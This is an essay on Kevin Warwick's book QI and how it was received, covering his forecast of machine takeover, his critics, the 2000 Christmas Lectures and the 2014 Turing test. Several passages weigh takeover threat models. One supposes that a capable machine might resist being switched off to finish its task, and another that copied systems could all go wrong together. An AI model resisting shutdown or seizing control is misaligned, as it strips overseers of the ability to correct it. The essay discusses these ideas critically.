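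Bishop acknowledges that critics have attacked this argument at length. A common reply is that the mathematician knows only that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true, and this can usually be proved from the rules themselves. To know that the statement is true, the mathematician must also know that the rules are consistent, which is hard for rules complicated enough to describe a mind. The theorem also hasn't kept machines from doing outstanding mathematics, whatever it shows about minds in principle.

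### The forecast in 2026

In November 2026, four years before Warwick's deadline, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The night before Aaronson heard the news, someone at dinner had asked him whether such a proof was still several years away.

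A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the result concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look very similar, but the determinant is quick to calculate. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the size of the grid. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

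Warwick's forecast has done much better than that of Humphrys, who told his audience in 1997 that they wouldn't see full AI in their lifetimes. Warwick himself had become more cautious by 2019, when he told Abram in *Professor Kevin Warwick* that machines had not yet reached human-level intelligence and were perhaps not good at doing many different things. By late 2026 they had surpassed nearly everyone at mathematics. Warwick's own theory implies that whether they have surpassed people depends on who is judging, and someone who needs physical work done, such as plumbing, would probably still say they have not.

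Warwick was less successful in predicting how machines would advance. Very large networks did turn out to be important, but radar and infrared had little to do with the progress. The robots in *QI* explore their surroundings with unfamiliar senses and communicate in ways that people can't follow, whereas the leading systems of 2026 learned largely from human writing and answer in English.

### Would more intelligent machines take over?

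The machines have not come to dominate people. People chose to set them to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and companies decided when to publish the results. This is some evidence against a simple link between intelligence and control, but it is weak because proving theorems has never brought mathematicians much power either.

Warwick's 1997 essay contains a better counterexample. He imagines the birth of a superhuman with 1,000 times the normal human brain power, and says that we could drop it into the Thames in concrete boots one night and sleep soundly. If he is right, a vast advantage in intelligence isn't enough to defeat people. The superhuman loses because it is alone and the people around it act before it can.

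Warwick gave a more careful version of the argument in an interview with Christopher, published as *Kevin Warwick*. He argued that humans are dominant because of their intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it", and that something more intelligent *and* more powerful would most likely be in control. This version is much more plausible, but mainly because it adds the assumption that machines will have the power as well.

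Human history suggests the same amendment. If Humphrys is right that our intelligence is mostly in our culture, then humans control the earth because many people cooperate and build on what earlier generations learned. A person alone among lions is in danger, however clever. But this protects us only from a machine acting alone. Machines that can copy what they know to one another, as Happy and Bashful did on a very small scale, could have many of the advantages of a society.

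Bishop asks why a robot would set out to subjugate people unless its engineers had programmed it to. Humphrys similarly complains that Warwick never explains where his future tyranny would come from. But people didn't need a plan to dominate animals. Farmers who cleared a forest usually wanted a field and had no particular wish to rule the animals that lived there. A machine could likewise do great harm while pursuing a goal people gave it.

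Warwick told Abram about a harmless case involving Roger, a robot his students built to run a half marathon by staying two metres behind an infrared transmitter on Warwick's back. Partway through the race, Roger detected the sun, sped towards it and crashed at the side of the road. It was doing what its makers had designed it to do, but that wasn't what they wanted. A much more capable machine might also resist being switched off, simply because that would stop it from finishing its task.

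In the 1997 essay, Warwick also describes how people could lose control to machines that don't want anything. His example is a defence system that launches missiles automatically. Each side has a reason to let its machines fire sooner, and neither can safely switch them off during a war. Bishop agrees that such weapons are dangerous, though he blames "artificial stupidity". He cites two pricing programs on Amazon that kept responding to each other until an out-of-print book about flies cost almost $23.7 million. The same kind of escalation between armed robots could be catastrophic. Warwick's missile argument is better than the one about the sword, because it explains why people might hand over control and doesn't depend on machines being more intelligent than we are.

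Andrew's objection is harder for Warwick to answer. He points out that rebellious machines would face people working with all the machines that had stayed loyal, rather than unaided human brains, which makes a takeover look less likely. That is reassuring only if the loyal machines are about as capable as the rebels and really are loyal. If most of the machines were copies of the same system, they might all go wrong together.

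### Becoming a cyborg

Warwick's remedy was for people to become part machine. On pages 195 and 196 of *QI*, he writes that an implant could carry signals between a person's nervous system and a computer, and perhaps, in time, thoughts. Griffiths writes in Times Higher Education that Warwick thinks our "only hope" is to become cyborgs, combining the abilities of computers and human brains. Warwick told Salon that it was "a race against time". The abstract of a later talk, published by BCS Edinburgh (2001), is more tentative and ends with the question of whether implants will provide the answer people hope for.

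It isn't clear that implants would let people keep up with machines. We already use computers through screens and keyboards, and an implant would help only if that slow connection were our main limitation. If machines become much better than brains at everything that matters, adding a brain to a machine may contribute very little. Bishop can argue that a person working with an AI will always beat the AI alone, because he thinks minds do something computers can't. Warwick can't use that argument, since he told Christopher that he didn't believe minds had any such ability.

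The remedy would also leave many people out, because if greater intelligence brings dominance, cyborgs will dominate everyone without an implant. Warwick accepted this, telling Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* that people who refused would be "some sort of subspecies", as cows are now. In 1997 he had warned of farms for humans, and his remedy would do little to protect people without implants from similar treatment by cyborgs.

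Even cyborgs might come under machine control. Warwick notes in *QI* that signals could also travel from the machine to the brain. If the more intelligent party always ends up in control, a cyborg's machine half should end up controlling its human half.

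## How was the book received, and what did Warwick do with its ideas?

Sian Griffiths reviewed *QI* for Times Higher Education on 8 December 2000. She writes that Warwick's forecast of rule by machines, put baldly, sounds "supremely silly", but she thinks he makes a lot of sense in the argument leading up to it. She calls his attack on IQ tests timely, because universities seemed likely to start using them to choose students, and finds his observations about theories of intelligence "thought-provoking and lucid".

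Griffiths complains mainly about Warwick's manner. He litters the book with phrases such as "absolute rubbish" and "plainly daft", and enjoys attacking well-known academics such as Penrose and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Griffiths senses that he has something to prove, and suspects that this is why he pushes his argument to sensational extremes. She says the habit has not helped him with more cautious colleagues.

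She also repeats one of his jokes. Early in the book, Warwick asks which university is the odd one out: Cambridge, Oxford, Newcastle or Reading. The answer is Cambridge, because he has never taught there. This is a better criticism of odd-one-out questions than it looks, since nobody can find the "right" answer without knowing what the setter had in mind. (Reading is just as good an answer, as the only one that is also an everyday English word.)

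Griffiths was not a neutral reviewer. She had edited *Predictions* (1999), to which Warwick contributed, and had promoted it with him at the Edinburgh Book Festival. When the feminist writer Andrea Dworkin made a remark there about mad scientists, Warwick calmly explained how implants might help disabled people, and Griffiths says he won the audience over. She ends her review by saying that universities would be "a lot more fun" with more professors like him. Since she clearly liked him, her complaint about hype probably deserves more weight than her praise. But she doesn't consider how psychologists would defend IQ tests or say which step of the takeover argument is wrong.

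Hers seems to be the only press review still in circulation, so there is little record of what people thought of the book. The publisher promised that *QI* would "stimulate widespread argument and discussion", but LibraryThing, a website where people catalogue their books, has no reader reviews of it.

On Goodreads, a similar site, 31 people have rated the book, giving it an average of about 3.5 stars out of 5. Five left comments. One called the book "mind blowing", singled out the theory of subjective intelligence and praised Warwick for never hyping his work, though Griffiths thought the opposite. Another enjoyed the examples of animal and insect intelligence but thought their point was self-evident and described the book as "dumbed-down science to the point of pseudo-science". A third reader gave up before the end. We can't learn much about readers in general from so few people, all of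 whom chose to respond.

The complaint that Warwick's point is self-evident has some merit, since most people would agree that a bee is good at being a bee. But the point is harder to act on than to accept, and scientists have still given octopuses tasks that may not have interested them.

### The Christmas Lectures

Another Goodreads reader came to *QI* as a child, after watching Warwick give the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures in 2000. These lectures have introduced young people to science since 1825, and Warwick's appointment caused a much bigger argument than his book did. His critics questioned whether he should speak for AI in public, but did not discuss *QI*. Times Higher Education reported on 15 December that some scientists called him a "buffoon" and others were shocked that he should follow Michael Faraday, who started the series.

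Simon Colton made a more considered case on behalf of the committee of the SSAISB, Britain's largest and oldest AI society. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) calls both Warwick and Penrose "computologers", who use computer science to predict the future much as astrologers use astronomy. He says AI researchers avoid long-term predictions and instead automate tasks that humans use intelligence for, such as proving theorems and harmonising melodies. Because Warwick's opinions were far from the majority view, the committee did not accept him as a spokesman and thought giving him the lectures endangered "the public perception of science".

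The committee's point about spokesmen was reasonable, since children watching the lectures would probably assume that most experts agreed with Warwick. But the majority can be wrong, and Colton doesn't say which of Warwick's premises is false. The comparison with astrologers is partly unfair, because *QI* gives a date by which readers can check the forecast. However, Warwick also makes intelligence depend on who is judging it, so he can decide afterwards what he meant, as an astrologer can.

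The committee didn't entirely avoid long-term predictions either. Times Higher Education reported that its members were considering a conference called "robots won't rule". Colton had offered theorem-proving as a sober alternative to Warwick's speculation, but it has since provided some of the best evidence for Warwick's forecast about machine intelligence.

Colton also criticizes the chip that a doctor placed under Warwick's skin in 1998, after which Warwick claimed to be a cyborg. Colton says a badge on Warwick's shirt would have worked just as well. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who later became well known for his own warnings about AI, had written in a 1999 online message that he strongly approved of Warwick's "high-tech playfulness".

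Colton was right about the 1998 chip, but the implants Warwick proposes in *QI* would exchange signals with the nervous system, which a badge can't do. In March 2002, surgeons connected electrodes to a nerve in Warwick's arm, and he used signals from it to control a robot arm. This was an advance on the badge, but still far from the transmission of thoughts he had suggested might follow.

The Royal Institution stood by its choice. Its director of operations, Alan Winter, told Times Higher Education that the institution had received 28 complaints, some of them "remarkably similar", and that a certain sector of robotics "has it in for Kevin". He and Warwick both said that the lectures were meant to make young people enthusiastic about science. This only partly addressed Colton's worry about what Warwick would make them enthusiastic about.

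The lectures took up the book's theme, at least as a question. *RI Christmas Lectures 2000*, a summary by the producer, Windfall Films, asks whether humans are "being left behind" and who will be best suited to thrive in a world of better, faster and stronger robots. Warwick was more cheerful in *The race to control the robot*, an article for schools, than in *QI*. He wrote that children who got involved with computers and robotics would be the ones to "control what happens to us all".

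Ralph Rayner, who took his youngest son to all the lectures, found them "balanced and thought-provoking". In a letter to Times Higher Education in January 2001, he complained that academics seem to criticise any scientist who reaches a wide audience. Rayner had seen the lectures, whereas Colton wrote about them as still to come. But Rayner was one member of the audience, and he doesn't say how Warwick handled the takeover forecast.

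Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex had made a different criticism in February 2000, six months before *QI* came out. The Register's *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg* quotes him comparing Warwick to the people who strapped feathered wings to their arms and jumped off towers. He argued that such self-experiments had contributed nothing serious to the science of flight. This seems about right as a criticism of the first implant, but the comparison supports Warwick's forecast more than Whitby intended, because the tower jumpers were right that people would fly one day and wrong only about how. Warwick similarly expected machines to advance rapidly, but overrated radar and infrared.

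Warwick's best-known reply to his critics came when The Guardian asked how he felt about the way some of the media saw his work. He said that going out on a limb "probably makes a few people jealous more than anything else". Some critics may have been jealous, but they could still have been right. He gave a better answer during the dispute over the lectures, when he suggested that it was arrogant to say humans would always be more intelligent than machines. That answer addressed the question, though few of his critics had said "always".

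Attacks on Warwick's reliability matter more for some parts of *QI* than for others. Readers can judge the argument about the sword of life for themselves, and Warwick's liking for publicity doesn't affect its merit. But they have to trust his account of the student experiment. The Register observed that the experiment reached the newspapers in August 2000, just in time to publicise the book. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* noted that Warwick carefully lists his many media appearances in his autobiography, *I, Cyborg*, and also admits that people had criticised him for wanting them.

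The book gave Warwick some standing as an expert on the mind. In October 2001, the Daily Telegraph quoted him in a feature about the stage mind-reader Marc Salem and introduced him as the author of *QI*. The Register (2001) complained that he had become an expert in psychology too. This was a milder form of the problem that worried Colton's committee.

### The Chinese room and the textbook

Warwick next joined a philosophical debate about machine intelligence with *Alien encounters* (Warwick, 2002), an eleven-page essay in *Views into the Chinese Room*, a collection on Searle's thought experiment. Anthony Freeman, reviewing the collection in Times Higher Education's *Output* (2003), says that most contributors criticised Searle and that Warwick was among those who drew on empirical studies and robot research. The essay's title recalls the alien in Warwick's later textbook.

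The theory in *QI* suggests a reply to Searle, whether or not Warwick used it in the essay. Searle holds that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them, while the contents of a mind are meaningful in themselves. According to Freeman, he complains in his own contribution to the collection that people fail to separate what depends on an observer from what doesn't. Warwick thinks that human intelligence depends on an observer as well. If he is right, we can't deny that a computer is intelligent just because its intelligence depends on an observer.

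Searle has a good answer to this, which is that a woman alone on an island still understands English, although nobody is there to judge her. Her understanding doesn't depend on observers, even if we let them decide what to call intelligent. The reply from *QI* therefore works only if intelligence doesn't require understanding, which Warwick would have to argue separately.

In 2011, eleven years after Colton's committee refused to accept him as a spokesman for AI, Warwick brought many of QI's ideas into his introductory textbook on the subject. The publisher's page for the textbook quotes Nick Smith of Engineering and Technology Magazine, who called it "a brilliant primer" for people outside the field.

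### The 2014 Turing test

The most public test of whether Warwick still held the views in *QI* came in June 2014, when the University of Reading organised a Turing test competition at the Royal Society in London. Warwick was by then at Coventry University and a visiting professor at Reading. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Computer Weekly's *Turing Test 2014 marks historic milestone in artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that five programs took part in five-minute conversations, and that one of them, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy and convinced a third of the judges. Warwick said that "this milestone will go down in history as one of the most exciting".

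Many people disagreed. *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (*Physics Today*, 2014) summarised the complaint that Eugene's character, a Ukrainian boy, covered up odd answers. Vladimir Veselov, one of the program's developers, told reporters that the team had spent a lot of time on "a character with a believable personality" (*Human or machine?*, MPR News, 2014). A judge who makes allowances for a child writing in a foreign language will overlook many mistakes that would otherwise reveal a machine.

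The result was also very close. Eugene fooled ten of the 30 judges, and a program had to fool more than 30 per cent to pass. If one of those ten had decided differently, Eugene would have scored exactly 30 per cent and failed. With so few judges, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so another panel could easily have reached a different verdict.

The pass mark is questionable too. In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He was forecasting the progress of computers, and he didn't say that a machine that reached this level would count as thinking. A post on a Harvard blog, *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), rejected Warwick's claim outright. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) describes its result as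 the first time a machine has passed, which implies that Eugene did not.

Even if Eugene had passed easily, it would seem odd for Warwick to celebrate, because a Turing test judges machines by a human standard. On page 184 of *QI*, he calls it biased to expect machines to communicate in a human language, which the test requires. The test can even penalise a machine for being better than a person. Turing pointed out that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because accurate answers would give it away.

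There is a good case, however, that Warwick was consistent, because people can admire a difficult feat without treating it as a measure of intelligence. A man who imitates a nightingale so well that other nightingales answer him has done something remarkable, but nobody would say that this made him as intelligent as a nightingale. In his description of the test, quoted by MPR News, Warwick says that a computer passes when it convinces enough interrogators that it is human, but not that it must therefore be intelligent.

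Warwick and his colleague Huma Shah later asked, in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), what importance a pass has, "if any", and considered the idea that it means machines have achieved human-like intelligence. They list "deception detection" among the paper's subjects. Deception is a good reason to care about the result, because a fraudster could use a machine that passes for a person, however little it understands.

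The theory of subjective intelligence also helps Warwick. If judges may choose which abilities count, some may choose human conversation, and he then objects only to people who insist that everyone else choose it too.

This defence works if the milestone was in imitating people, but it fits less well with the University of Reading's announcement, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), which called the result a milestone "in artificial intelligence". By the standards of *QI*, a robot that navigated by radar without using language might have been a bigger milestone.
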